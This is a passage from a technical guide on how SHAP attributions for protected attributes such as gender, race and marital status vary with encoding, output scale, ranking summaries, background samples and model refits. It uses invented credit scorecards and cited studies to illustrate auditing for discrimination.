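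Adding up the columns' attributions is exact for additive models under the marginal version, but not in general. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) show in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* that splitting a categorical feature adds players to the game, which can change the attributions of every feature. They tested conditional attributions on a model with one categorical and three numeric features. In the example they plot, the signs of the attributions depended on whether they used one-hot encoding, dummy encoding or neither. Across 1,000 new rows, the errors were often large, and dummy encoding did worse than one-hot. They recommend treating all the columns of one feature as a single player, as with a group of related features.

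The Alibi tutorial compares summing the columns' Shapley values with grouping the columns, using a logistic regression and 128 people. Both approaches gave the same ranking of 12 features, with marital status first and sex fifth. This agreement is expected for a model that is additive in log-odds, so it is weak evidence that the approaches would also agree for tree models.

A simpler solution is to explain the whole pipeline, including the encoding step, so that SHAP handles only the original marital status column. Hwang and colleagues do this because filling in one-hot columns separately can produce a person who belongs to two categories at once. Patel does it too, and notes that if analysts compress the background data into cluster centers, the center of several category codes may be a fraction, which the encoder turns into a person with no occupation.

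### Brackets and merged categories

Developers also decide how finely to divide an attribute. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* tests the effect of this choice using gradient-boosted trees and 2018 data for Virginia from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey. One table has 46,144 people and eight features for predicting an income above $50,000. The other has 25,524 people and 16 features for predicting public health insurance.

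In the first set of experiments, the researchers trained a new model for each way of dividing the data. They grouped age into brackets of equal width or brackets with equal numbers of people. With 5 or 10 brackets, the rank of age moved by up to 20 places for some people, compared with its rank when the model used exact ages. Where age had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places. (The income table has only eight features, so a shift of 20 places is possible only if the ranking counts one-hot columns separately. Many of those columns probably have tiny attributions, and a feature can pass a lot of them without changing much.)

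For race, they trained models that could distinguish only one group from everyone else. The average attribution for race was lower in each of these models than in a model with four racial categories. When the model could distinguish only White people, the average fell slightly, but the share of people for whom race ranked first fell sharply. When it could distinguish only Asian people, race ranked first for very few people, but its average attribution among them was higher than in the four-category model.

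These are refits, so the models differ. A model given only whether someone is under 50 can learn less from age than one given the exact age, and a smaller attribution may accurately reflect this. The same applies to marital status. Suppose a scorecard takes 20 points from divorced applicants and treats everyone else alike, and that 50 percent of applicants are married, 30 percent have never married and 20 percent are divorced. A developer merges the last two groups into "unmarried" and retrains the scorecard on the same outcomes. The best fit now takes 8 points from everyone in the merged group.

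| | Married | Never married | Divorced | Mean absolute attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three categories | +4 | +4 | −16 | 6.4 |
| Two categories, after the refit | +4 | −4 | −4 | 4 |

Marital status now looks less important, and the scorecard penalizes divorced people less. But it has begun to penalize people who never married, which the shorter bar in the importance chart does not show.

The second set of experiments kept the trained model fixed and changed only the values it received during the explanation. For one person in the income data, age ranked first with a weight of 0.99. When the researchers grouped age into 12 equal brackets and used each bracket's median, age fell to fifth, with a weight of 0.37. In the insurance data, merging White and Black people into one category brought the attribution for race close to zero. Someone could also group data this way to hide a protected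 attribute on purpose, so an auditor should ask for the ungrouped data.

Even when the model stays the same, however, its input can change. Patel proves that for KernelSHAP, rounding age inside the pipeline is equivalent to rounding the person's age and every age in the background data, then explaining the original model. Changing the person's age in this way may well change the explanation.

Patel measured how much of the change in attributions comes from rounding age and how much from the explanation method's own randomness. The study used the census income data, a fixed random forest and 120 people. Patel grouped age into 3, 5 or 10 brackets, of equal width or with equal numbers of people, and explained every prediction with KernelSHAP and LIME. LIME is an older method that fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs near one person and uses the linear model's coefficients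 as the explanation. Both methods rely on random sampling, so Patel also ran each one repeatedly on the unchanged data to measure how much the attributions vary from sampling alone.

| | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Settings in which rounding moved age's attribution more than a rerun did | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Size of the change relative to a rerun | 2.4 to 59 times | 0.06 to 3.2 times |
| People with a large change in age's attribution but the same predicted class | 45 to 94 percent | 0 to 55 percent |

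The predictions barely changed. Between 0.8 and 5.8 percent of the 120 people switched predicted class, and the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks people, started at 0.914 and never fell below 0.910. A developer who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the brackets made no difference.

Patel doesn't recommend LIME over SHAP, even though LIME looks more robust here. SHAP's efficiency axiom requires any change in the output to show up in some feature's attribution, while LIME can absorb it in a constant term. LIME's results also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between reruns, which could hide a real effect.

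Patel's overall rankings were much more stable than those in the earlier experiments. The three most important features stayed the same for the typical person in every setting. Age itself moved by at least one place for 80 percent of people under SHAP, but only with the coarsest brackets. Patel ranked 12 whole features rather than dozens of one-hot columns, which may explain part of the difference, although the data and models differed too. A study of one data set, one feature and 120 people can't show how often brackets matter. The results suggest that the sizes of contributions change more easily than the top of the ranking, so a statement like "age contributed 5 percentage points" needs a note on how the developer encoded age.

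### Log-odds, probabilities and decisions

A classifier's prediction can be expressed as a probability, *p*, or as log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 0.5, for example, has log-odds of 0. According to the documentation for SHAP's *waterfall plot*, the library explains XGBoost classifiers, a common type of boosted-tree model, in log-odds by default. The figures from Grau and colleagues and from Patel are in probabilities, so they aren't comparable with the bars in a default SHAP plot of an XGBoost classifier.

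If being unmarried has an attribution of 0.4 in log-odds, it raises the predicted probability of default from 50 to about 60 percent for one borrower, but from 2.0 to only about 3.0 percent for a much safer one. The odds of default rise by a factor of about 1.5 in both cases. The smaller increase in probability can still change a decision, because a lender that rejects everyone above 2.5 percent would turn the safer borrower down.

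The unit can also change which feature comes first. Take the first invented scorecard, which gives extra points to men with high incomes, and its four equally common kinds of applicant. Suppose the lender approves applicants with at least 60 points, so only men with high incomes pass. An analyst can explain the points of a woman with a high income, or explain the decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection:

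| Output | Average | Her output | Gender's attribution | Income's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 50 | 52 | −6 | +8 |
| Decision | 0.25 | 0 | −0.375 | +0.125 |

The ranking changes too. In points, income's bar was 10 and gender's was 4, but for decisions both are 0.25, so gender matters more relative to income for her rejection than for her points.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared explanations on different output scales for logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed features. They simulated a million people for each setting. In one setting, the average log-odds were 0 and one feature had twice the effect of the other (standard deviations of 2 and 1 in log-odds). The sign of an attribution differed between the log-odds and probability explanations for 6 percent of the sample, and between the log-odds and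 accept-or-reject explanations for 22 percent. The log-odds and accept-or-reject explanations also had different top features for 7 percent.

An attribution can change sign between log-odds and probability, even though a higher log-odds always means a higher probability, because the probability curve flattens out toward 0 and 1. When most people are above 0.5, uncertainty about a person's features lowers their expected probability, since the possible gains in probability are smaller than the possible losses. Learning any feature removes some of that uncertainty, so a feature whose value is exactly average gets 0 in log-odds but a positive attribution in probability.

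The output scale also affects global rankings. When one of two features had five times the other's effect in log-odds, its mean absolute attribution in probability was 6.4 times the other's. With more features, the order can change. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows this by converting TreeSHAP's log-odds attributions into probabilities and plotting both.

Two analysts who both work in log-odds may still get different results, because the log-odds of an average probability need not equal the average of the log-odds. Sudjianto and Burakov illustrate this with a case in which the log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal probability. The average of the log-odds is 2, but the average probability is about 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of only 1.05. TreeSHAP's default for XGBoost starts from the average of the log-odds, while KernelSHAP with its logit setting,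 which the Alibi tutorial uses, starts from the log-odds of the average probability.

Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the output that the organization uses. For a lender, that is the decision if it only accepts or rejects applicants, and the probability if it estimates losses. This makes sense for protected attributes, since discrimination law is mostly about decisions. But attributions for decisions jump at the cutoff, so two nearly identical applicants on either side can get very different explanations. Reporting the score as well as the decision makes those jumps easier to recognize.

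### How a ranking favors evenly split features

The usual bar plot shows mean absolute attributions, and for a yes/no feature in an additive model there is a simple formula for the length of the bar. Let β be the feature's coefficient and *p* the share of people who have it, both in the background data and among the people whose predictions the analyst explains. A person with the feature gets β(1 − *p*), and a person without it gets −β*p*. Averaging the absolute values gives

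$$p\,|\beta|(1-p) + (1-p)\,|\beta|\,p = 2p(1-p)\,|\beta|$$

The factor 2*p*(1 − *p*) has a maximum of 0.5, when *p* is one half, and is only 0.095 when *p* is 5 percent. Gender usually divides people fairly evenly, so the factor multiplying its coefficient is close to the maximum.

Suppose an invented scorecard adds 10 points for men, who are half of the applicants, and takes 40 points from widowed applicants, who are 5 percent. Gender ranks above widowhood in the usual plot, but most other ways of summarizing the attributions reverse the order:

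| Summary | Gender (10 points, half of people) | Widowhood (40 points, 5 percent of people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | 5 | 3.8 |
| Root mean square | 5 | 8.7 |
| Largest absolute attribution | 5 | 38 |
| Range, from lowest to highest | 10 | 40 |

The documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot* shows how to sort features by the largest absolute value instead of the mean. The root mean square, which *CIMLA* (2023) uses to compare causal networks, squares the attributions before averaging them, so large ones count for more. For a yes/no feature in an additive model, the root mean square equals |β| times the square root of *p*(1 − *p*).

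*Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the proceedings of a symposium in the Upper Rhine region, describes the range. In this example, the range recovers the coefficient exactly, however rare the feature is. But one or two people determine both the range and the maximum, and in a complicated model those people may be outliers. The proceedings also describe a smoothed version that averages over people with similar values, which helps for age but would do little for a yes/no feature.

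The formula also explains a discrepancy in the Alibi tutorial, where KernelSHAP ranked race last of the 12 features but a calculation that the tutorial calls exact ranked it sixth. The sixth place is probably the mistake, because the "exact" code multiplies each coefficient by the person's value without subtracting the average. This doesn't affect numeric columns, which Alibi's developers had already centered on zero. But the column for White people is 1 for 85 percent of people in the training data, so the omission raises its mean absolute Shapley value from 0.25 to 0.85 times the coefficient. The developers instead attribute the gap to KernelSHAP's approximations and to a small background sample, in which 89 of 100 people were White.

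### What an average can conceal

Because the bars have no sign, *φ-Table* (2025) uses the SHAP ranking only to choose features, then fits a separate statistical summary to estimate their direction and uncertainty. For gender, a signed average for each group is often enough. SHAP's *bar plot* function can also draw separate bars for men and women, but these still show absolute values and still depend on group size.

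Interactions can cause a more serious problem, because they can cancel a feature's general effect before any averaging takes place. Take an invented scorecard with these scores, and let the four kinds of applicant be equally common:

| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 40 | 40 |
| Man | 30 | 70 |

Among people with low incomes, men score 10 points less than women, yet everyone in that group gets an attribution of 0 for gender. Being a man adds 5 points on average across the population, and the exception for low incomes subtracts 5, so the two cancel. At high incomes the attributions are +10 for men and −10 for women, and the bar shows 5. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) proposes adding up the sizes of the effects instead, which would give 10 here.

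*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, 2025) examines when it is safe to remove a feature with a small average attribution. It suggests shuffling every column separately before computing and averaging the attributions. A small average on the shuffled data does justify removing the feature, but shuffling creates unrealistic rows.

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) describes the mean absolute attribution as a heuristic and proposes SAGE, which divides up the model's predictive performance instead of its outputs. If the 40-point penalty for widowed applicants made predictions worse, SAGE could give it a negative value, even though widowed applicants would still lose 40 points. An auditor looking for discrimination should therefore care more about the outputs.

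### What to check in a ranked plot

Before drawing conclusions from the position of gender or marital status, an analyst should find out:

1. What each bar represents. There should be one bar per original attribute, with signed attributions added up for each person first, or with all the columns of the attribute treated as one player.
2. How the developer grouped the values. If marital status has only two categories, or age has wide brackets, it is worth comparing the result with the finest version available and noting whether the model was refitted.
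3. The unit. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) sets a good example by stating that its values are changes in predicted probability and by reporting one figure per clinical variable.
4. The summary and the people it covers. Sorting by the largest absolute value, next to the default, takes one extra line of code and can reveal a large effect on a small group.
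5. The size of each group. In a roughly additive model, dividing the bar for a yes/no feature by 2*p*(1 − *p*) recovers the coefficient. In the example above, 5 divided by 0.5 gives 10 points for gender, and 3.8 divided by 0.095 gives 40 for widowhood.
6. The direction. Signed averages for men and women, split further by income or another feature that may interact with gender, show who gains and whether the effect reverses.
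7. The gaps between bars. Two features with nearly equal bars can swap places when the analyst reruns the software or retrains the model, so a difference of one place may mean nothing.

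## Measuring how much the attribution varies between runs

Repeated runs of a SHAP analysis can differ in the background rows, the coalitions the software evaluates, and the model itself.

### Three sources of variation

Analysts usually draw the background rows at random from a much larger table, so each draw gives a slightly different comparison group. When there are many features, KernelSHAP also evaluates only some of the coalitions, so its regression can return different values each time. Training adds more variation because neural networks start from random weights, many tree models use random subsets of rows or columns, and the training data are a sample. Two equally accurate models can therefore use gender differently, especially when the weight can be split between gender and related columns in more than one way.

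| Source of variation | KernelSHAP | TreeSHAP, interventional | TreeSHAP, path-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled background rows | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sampled coalitions | Yes, unless it evaluates all of them | No | No |
| Trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Exact computation for trees removes only the second source of variation. The first, the choice of background rows, remains in interventional mode unless the analyst uses every available row. Path-dependent mode avoids it but is still a poor choice, because its attributions depend on the trees' layout. No explanation method can remove the third source, retraining, because a retrained model is a different model with its own correct Shapley values.

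SHAP's defaults can hide the first source of variation. By default, its `sample` function uses a fixed random seed and picks the same 100 rows every time. The `Independent` class, which prepares background data for tables, uses that function to cut any larger table to 100 rows unless the analyst raises the limit, according to the SHAP documentation. An analyst who supplies 30,000 rows to this class and runs the code twice may get identical attributions and conclude that they are stable, when both runs used the same 100 people. Since version 0.52.0, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the library logs a message when it cuts the data, but Python doesn't display messages at that level by default.

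Reruns also give identical attributions when you supply no background data. Since version 0.47, SHAP's tree explainer has had an `auto` setting, which uses interventional mode if there are background rows and path-dependent mode if there are none.

### A confidence interval for one person's attribution

A marginal attribution is the average of many one-to-one comparisons, so the usual formula for the uncertainty of an average applies. Merrick and Taly give the 95 percent confidence interval as

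$$\bar{\phi}_i \pm \frac{1.96 \times s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where *N* is the number of reference rows and *s* is the standard deviation of the feature's attributions against the individual rows. If *s* is 0.8, then 100 references give 1.96 × 0.8 / 10, or ±0.16, and 1,000 references give ±0.05. Ten times as many rows make the interval only about three times narrower. An analyst can also turn the formula around, estimating *s* from a small pilot run and then solving for *N*.

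One prediction from a bike-rental model shows how wide the interval can be. With 100 randomly chosen references, the hour of the day had an attribution of −10 rentals, with an interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set as references, the mean was 3 and the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. The first estimate had the wrong sign, and an ordinary SHAP plot would not have shown the error.

For gender, the error depends on the share of men in the background population. Under the invented scorecard that adds 10 points for men, a woman's attribution is 0 against another woman and −10 against a man. When half the population is male, *s* is 5, so a woman's attribution averaged over 100 references is −5 ± 1.0. When 90 percent are men, *s* is 3. A woman then gets −9 ± 0.6 and a man gets +1 ± 0.6, so the man's error is more than half the size of his attribution.

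Explaining more applicants doesn't fix this, because every explanation uses the same background sample. Suppose 90 percent of applicants are men, and the analyst averages the absolute attributions for gender over all applicants. The correct average is 1.8. If the 100 background rows happen to include 84 men, the average will be 2.3, and if they include 96 men, it will be 1.3. For this scorecard, drawing exactly 90 men and 10 women would remove the error. In a model with interactions, some error would remain, because the men and women drawn would still differ from sample to sample in other ways.

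When the software also samples the orders in which it adds features, Merrick and Taly pair each reference with its own random set of orders. The same formula, applied to the resulting values, then covers the error from sampling both references and orders. It doesn't cover the third source of variation, because the model stays fixed throughout.

Nor does a narrow interval mean that the individual comparisons agree, because more references shrink the interval but leave *s* about the same.

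The conditional version has no equally simple confidence interval because it doesn't split into one-to-one comparisons. The 2026 paper *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that two leading software packages for conditional importance provide no confidence intervals with established guarantees. Analysts using them have to rely on repeated runs.

### What a larger background changes

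In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a small neural network to predict deaths among 44,918 intensive-care admissions. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 different backgrounds and explained the same 13,476 admissions with each one.

For age, the variance of the attributions, summed over all those admissions, fell from 153 with 100 rows to 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. The formula for the interval implies that ten times as many rows should cut the variance to about a tenth. The actual reduction ranged from a factor of about 5 for heart rate to 23 for sodium, so the formula is a reasonable but inexact guide for this measure.

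They also divided the ranking into quarters and measured how much each quarter overlapped between runs, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The average index rose from 0.87 with 100 background rows to 0.92 with 1,000. The exact order of neighboring features was much less stable, and their score for it rose from 0.43 to 0.64. So even with 1,000 background rows, an analyst can be more confident that a feature ranks near the top than that it ranks third rather than fourth.

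The top and bottom quarters were more stable than the middle two, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP ranks the most and least important features more reliably than moderately important ones. This pattern is partly a result of the measure, because a feature in a middle quarter can move up or down, while a feature in the top or bottom quarter can move in only one direction. The study used one data set and one type of model, so its exact figures may not apply to a credit model.

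They advise doing a trial run with about 100 background rows to estimate how much computation a larger background would need, then using as many rows as the available computing resources allow.

### Rerunning the explanation of a fixed model

Hwang and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on how far SHAP explanations vary between runs. In their main example, a model trained on German credit data gives an applicant a 94 percent probability of being a bad credit risk. One run of the explanation gives credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons. Another run, with the same model and the same applicant, gives savings, checking account status and credit history. Over five runs, the applicant's attributions varied as follows:

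| Feature | Median attribution | Lowest to highest | Range of ranks | Runs in which it was in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
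| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

This applicant is an extreme case. For the typical person in the same data, three features each ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

The full experiment covers four data sets: incomes in Virginia (45,960 people), Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers), German Credit (988) and a diabetes data set (392). On each, the researchers trained five types of model: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, a standard neural network and FT-Transformer, a larger neural network designed for tabular data. They explained the predictions with KernelSHAP and a related method, using 100 background rows.

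Two separate random seeds allowed them to compare the sources of variation. To study the explanation method, they kept the trained model fixed and drew five different backgrounds. To study the model, they kept the background setting fixed and trained it five times. Five runs make ten pairs for each person, and they compared each pair in several ways, including:

- the distance between the two sets of attributions, treated as points in space
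- the Jaccard overlap of the top three features
- rank-biased overlap, which compares whole rankings but gives more weight to the top

They compared each difference with a benchmark based on simulated random explanations. By the first measure, the explanations looked stable, because the share of pairs that exceeded the benchmark rounded to 0 percent for every model and data set. The top-three lists looked much less stable. With randomly drawn backgrounds, FT-Transformer's lists exceeded the benchmark in 24 percent of pairs for the income data, 28 percent for German Credit, 30 percent for diabetes and 49 percent for Give Me Some Credit.

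Those percentages depend heavily on the thresholds. Replacing a single feature in a top-three list is enough to exceed the threshold for lists, so 49 percent means that the two lists had different members in about half of the pairs. The threshold for distance is much looser. The paper's formula puts it at about 0.12 for data with ten features, while explanations of the Give Me Some Credit models were typically only 0.006 to 0.010 away from the result with the full training data as background. The contrast between the two measures is real, and it arises because many attributions in these data are small and close together, so a tiny change can alter their order.

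How often the leading feature changes between runs is easier to interpret, because it doesn't need a reference value for comparison. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature differed in 42.9 percent of run pairs, and 68 percent of borrowers had at least two different leading features in five runs. It differed in only 4.4 percent of run pairs on German Credit and 5.9 percent on diabetes. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations of near-certain predictions sometimes varied more than those of borderline ones.

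#### Separating background rows from coalitions

More background rows helped. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of FT-Transformer pairs with different top-three lists fell from 49 percent with 100 rows to 19 percent with 1,600. The two small data sets are more informative about the cause, because there the researchers could use the whole training set as background:

| | Features | Coalitions evaluated | Top-three lists that still differed with the full background |
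|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | All 256 | About 0 percent |
| German Credit, neural networks | 16 | Up to 1,024 of 65,536 | About 9 to 13 percent |

An explanation has no randomness if the software uses the full background data and evaluates every coalition. On German Credit, the remaining differences between runs presumably come from sampling coalitions. An analyst can run the same check on any model by explaining the same person twice with the full background data.

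Give Me Some Credit has ten features, so all 1,024 coalitions fit within the budget. The 42.9 percent figure should therefore come almost entirely from the choice of background rows. Interventional TreeSHAP wouldn't have helped a tree model with so few features, because it would calculate the same quantity from the same 100 rows.

#### Refits and small data sets

Retraining generally caused more disagreement than redrawing the background on the two small data sets, and less on the two large ones. This makes sense, since a model trained on a few hundred people changes more when retrained than one trained on 36,000. But the comparison used backgrounds of 100 rows. Adding rows would reduce the variation from the explanation method but not the variation from the model, so an analyst with a large data set shouldn't conclude that retraining is unimportant.

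The refits also used the same borrowers for training and changed only the random seed. They don't show how the attributions would change with a different sample of borrowers, and the choice of sample could matter more for a protected attribute when the group is small.

#### Stable backgrounds that give a different answer

Using 100 K-means cluster centers as the background made repeated runs agree much better, but often on attributions that differed from those computed with the full training data. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations with cluster centers were about three to eight times as far from the full-data reference as those with random rows. For the decision tree, the list of the top three features differed from the reference in 89 percent of comparisons with cluster centers, 6 percent with random rows and 16 percent with CTE, a method that chooses a subset of rows to resemble the full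 data. Changing the background changes what the attributions measure, and the cluster centers changed it in the same way in every run.

The procedure works especially badly for gender. It rounds each center's value on a feature to the nearest value in the data, so a cluster that is 60 percent men is represented by a man. Suppose every cluster is 60 percent men and the scorecard adds 10 points for men. A woman's attribution should be −6 and a man's +4, but with the cluster centers as background, every run would give −10 for the woman and 0 for the man.

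Other ways of choosing the rows reduced the variation less. CTE lowered the rate at which the leading feature changed on Give Me Some Credit from 42.9 to 32.0 percent, but on the two small data sets the rate was slightly higher than with random rows. Switching to a conditional version on the diabetes data lowered the rate from 7.1 to 5.2 percent for FT-Transformer and from 9.0 to 5.8 percent for the standard network.

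#### Limits of the study

The researchers couldn't fully control which coalitions KernelSHAP sampled, because the seed setting that should fix the choice doesn't work. On German Credit, the "explanation" part of the variation therefore comes from both the choice of backgrounds and the choice of coalitions. The outputs of some neural networks also differed between the runs with sampled and full backgrounds, by as much as 0.22 in probability for FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, so the decision tree is better evidence about cluster centers than the neural networks are.

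The study uses only five runs, and the ten pairs they make aren't independent because each run appears in four of them. The main rates also come mostly from FT-Transformer, which many lenders wouldn't use for a table with ten columns. The study is strong evidence that a single SHAP run can be misleading, but its percentages don't predict those for any other model.

### How much refits change the ranking

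Tree models often give steadier feature rankings than neural networks when analysts retrain them. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), the average Jaccard overlap of the top five features between training seeds was 0.80 for gradient-boosted trees, 0.76 for a random forest and 0.38 for a neural network. (Two lists that share four of their five features have an overlap of 0.67.) The average overlap between different types of model was 0.44, although their accuracies differed by no more than four percentage points.

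Correlations between whole rankings are much higher, but mainly because most of the 47 features barely matter in any of the models. The same caution applies to the results of Lin and Wang (2025). *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* reports on 100 XGBoost models trained with different seeds on credit-card data from Taiwan. Its measure of overall agreement was 0.98 out of a possible 1. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four, yet one repayment indicator in the middle of the list ranged from 15th to 61st place. These changes did not show up in the models' performance, since the areas under the ROC curve were all between 0.774 and 0.781.

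The data include sex and marital status, but neither is among the five features with the highest average rank. Navya and colleagues found that marital status outranked every financial variable in what appear to be the same data. A different random seed probably doesn't explain the difference, because the top of the ranking was steady across 100 refits. Choices made before training or in computing the explanation are more likely causes. For example, Lin and Wang split marital status into several columns, which can divide its attribution among them.

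Attributions for correlated features vary much more between runs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that, across 50 XGBoost models trained on breast cancer data, the order of two highly correlated features flipped in 28 to 48 percent of cases, where 50 percent would mean the order was random. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) reports that one model trained on resampled heart-disease data ranked diastolic and systolic blood pressure as the two most important features, while some of the other models ranked them at the bottom. Sex and marital status overlap with family relationship in census data, so an analyst should expect their attributions to vary in a similar way.

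Refitting can take a lot of computation. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes a way to avoid it for trees by computing an interval for each attribution from a single model. The width of these intervals correlates with the variation between refits, so it can help decide which features to examine first. The width is only a proxy for that variation, so refitting is safer for a protected attribute.

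### Ranking features by their stability

Some researchers build stability into the ranking itself. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, draw a bootstrap sample, which means picking rows at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original data. They train a model on it, compute SHAP values for the people who weren't picked, and add up the absolute values for each feature. After many repetitions, each feature has a distribution of totals, and its score is

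$$\text{RoSHAP} = (1 - P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}$$

where *P*₀ is the share of runs in which the feature's total was zero, *m* is the median of the nonzero totals, and *s* is the standard deviation of all the totals. The score rewards features that are used often, have large attributions and vary little.

One test of bootstrapped SHAP rankings used simulated data with 600 rows and 1,000 features, only 10 of which were related to the outcome. The ranking from 1,000 bootstrap runs placed 8 of those 10 in the top 12, and the ranking from 10 runs also placed 8 there. An ordinary SHAP ranking from a single model placed 5 in the top 12 and gave zero importance to the feature with the strongest true effect.

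That is good evidence for repeating the analysis, but weak evidence for the formula. Xiang and colleagues compare RoSHAP with rankings from single runs and with other importance measures, but not with a plain average over the same bootstrap runs, so averaging alone might have recovered the same features. On one of their real data sets, which describes musk molecules, models built from the features each method selected performed about equally well.

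An invented example shows what dividing by *s* does. Suppose an analyst refits a lending model many times and gets these totals:

| Feature | Totals across refits | Mean | RoSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Median 10, standard deviation 4 | 10 | 25 |
| Account age | Median 2, standard deviation 0.1 | 2 | 40 |
| Sex | 10 in half of the refits, 0 in the other half | 5 | 10 |

The score ranks account age first, although income matters five times as much on average. It ranks sex last, although half of the refits rely on it as heavily as on income. Someone choosing genes to study in a laboratory may reasonably want to skip an unreliable candidate. In an audit, however, it matters that half of the refits rely on sex, and ranking sex last hides this.

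The standard deviation is also hard to estimate from a few runs. One simulated feature had a RoSHAP score of 780 with 10 runs and 339 with 1,000. So RoSHAP's bootstrap procedure is worth copying, but for a protected attribute the analyst should report the distribution instead of the score.

### A routine for repeating the analysis

1. Fix the question. Before any repetition, the analyst should settle on the value function, the population for the background, the encoding, the output scale and the people to explain. These people should be a fixed group that no refit trains on. Otherwise, changes in the question will look like random variation.

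2. Compute the interval. A pilot run with 100 background rows gives the standard deviation of the protected attribute's attribution, and the formula then shows how many rows are necessary. For a tree model, interventional TreeSHAP removes coalition sampling. For other models with up to about ten features, KernelSHAP can usually evaluate every coalition.

3. Repeat with new backgrounds. The analyst should keep the model fixed, draw at least five backgrounds of the chosen size with different seeds, and record the attribute's attribution and rank each time. It is worth checking that the software kept all the rows and that the seed really changed.

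4. Refit on resampled data. Each refit should use a new bootstrap sample and a new seed and repeat the whole training procedure, including any tuning. The background and the people to explain stay the same, so that any difference comes from the model. The analyst should also record each model's accuracy, to make sure the refits are comparable.

5. Report both kinds of variation separately. For the protected attribute, this means the signed average for each group with its interval, the range across refits, the range of ranks, and how often the attribute was among the top three or five.

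If refits are interchangeable, the chance that the attribution from one more refit falls outside the range of *n* earlier ones is 2/(*n* + 1). That chance is one in three after 5 refits and 5 percent after 39. The range from a handful of refits is therefore too narrow to present as the full range of possible results.

Measuring this variation can take a lot of computing. Explaining 9,000 borrowers with one KernelSHAP setting took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one graphics processor, and five runs took five times as long. Explaining a random sample of a few hundred borrowers would take far less time, but the sample would need to include enough people from each protected group.

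A report on the invented scorecard might say that gender lowers women's scores by 5.0 points on average (interval 4.7 to 5.3), that the figure ranged from 2.9 to 7.4 over 39 refits, and that gender ranked between second and fifth. A reader can then see that the estimate for this model is precise, but that retraining could easily produce a larger or smaller penalty.

### What each pattern of variation implies

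| What the analyst sees | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The attribution changes between backgrounds, but less with more rows | Too few background rows | Add rows, or fix the share of each protected group |
| It still changes between runs with the full background and a fixed model | Sampled coalitions | Evaluate more coalitions, or use an exact method |
| It is steady for one model but changes between refits, while the total for a group of related columns is steady | Correlated columns that divide the credit differently | Report the group's total as well |
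| The group's total also changes between refits | Too little data to settle how much the model should rely on these columns | Report the range, and collect more data if possible |
| The attribution is steady but its rank moves | Other features with nearly the same importance | Treat the features as tied |
| It is steady with cluster centers but different with random rows | The compressed background | Use real rows |
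| It is far from zero in every repetition | A consistent pattern, not chance | Investigate the model's use of the attribute |

If the sign of gender's attribution changes between refits, the training procedure doesn't reliably favor one group, so an analyst can't say that models of this kind penalize women. But the lender makes decisions with one model, and that model may have a clear and precisely measured penalty. The penalty still affects applicants, even if half of the refits would have treated them better. If those refits are equally accurate, the lender could probably have used a model without the penalty.

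## Testing whether the model uses the attribute and whether outcomes differ

An invented lender gives every applicant 40 points, adds 2 for men and adds 25 for married people. Half of the applicants are men, and 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women are married. In a SHAP plot, the bar for marital status is 12.5 points long and the bar for gender only 1, so the lender might conclude that gender hardly matters. But men average 57 points and women average 50:

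$$\underbrace{2}_{\text{gender column}} + \underbrace{25 \times (0.6 - 0.4)}_{\text{through marriage}} = 7$$

Changing the gender on an application moves the score by 2 points, which measures how much the model's output depends on that column. The 7-point gap is the difference in outcomes between men and women. The Shapley bar of 1 measures neither, so an analyst has to test for both separately.

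### How the two questions relate to the law

In law, disparate treatment is when a lender treats someone worse because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact is when a neutral rule leaves a protected group worse off without a good enough justification. Broadly, a model's dependence on the gender column is evidence of disparate treatment, and a gap in outcomes between men and women is evidence of disparate impact. In the invented scorecard, the 2 points for men are a disparate treatment problem. The 5 points that come through marriage look like a disparate impact problem for women, but US credit law also protects marital status, so the 25 points for marriage are a disparate treatment problem too.

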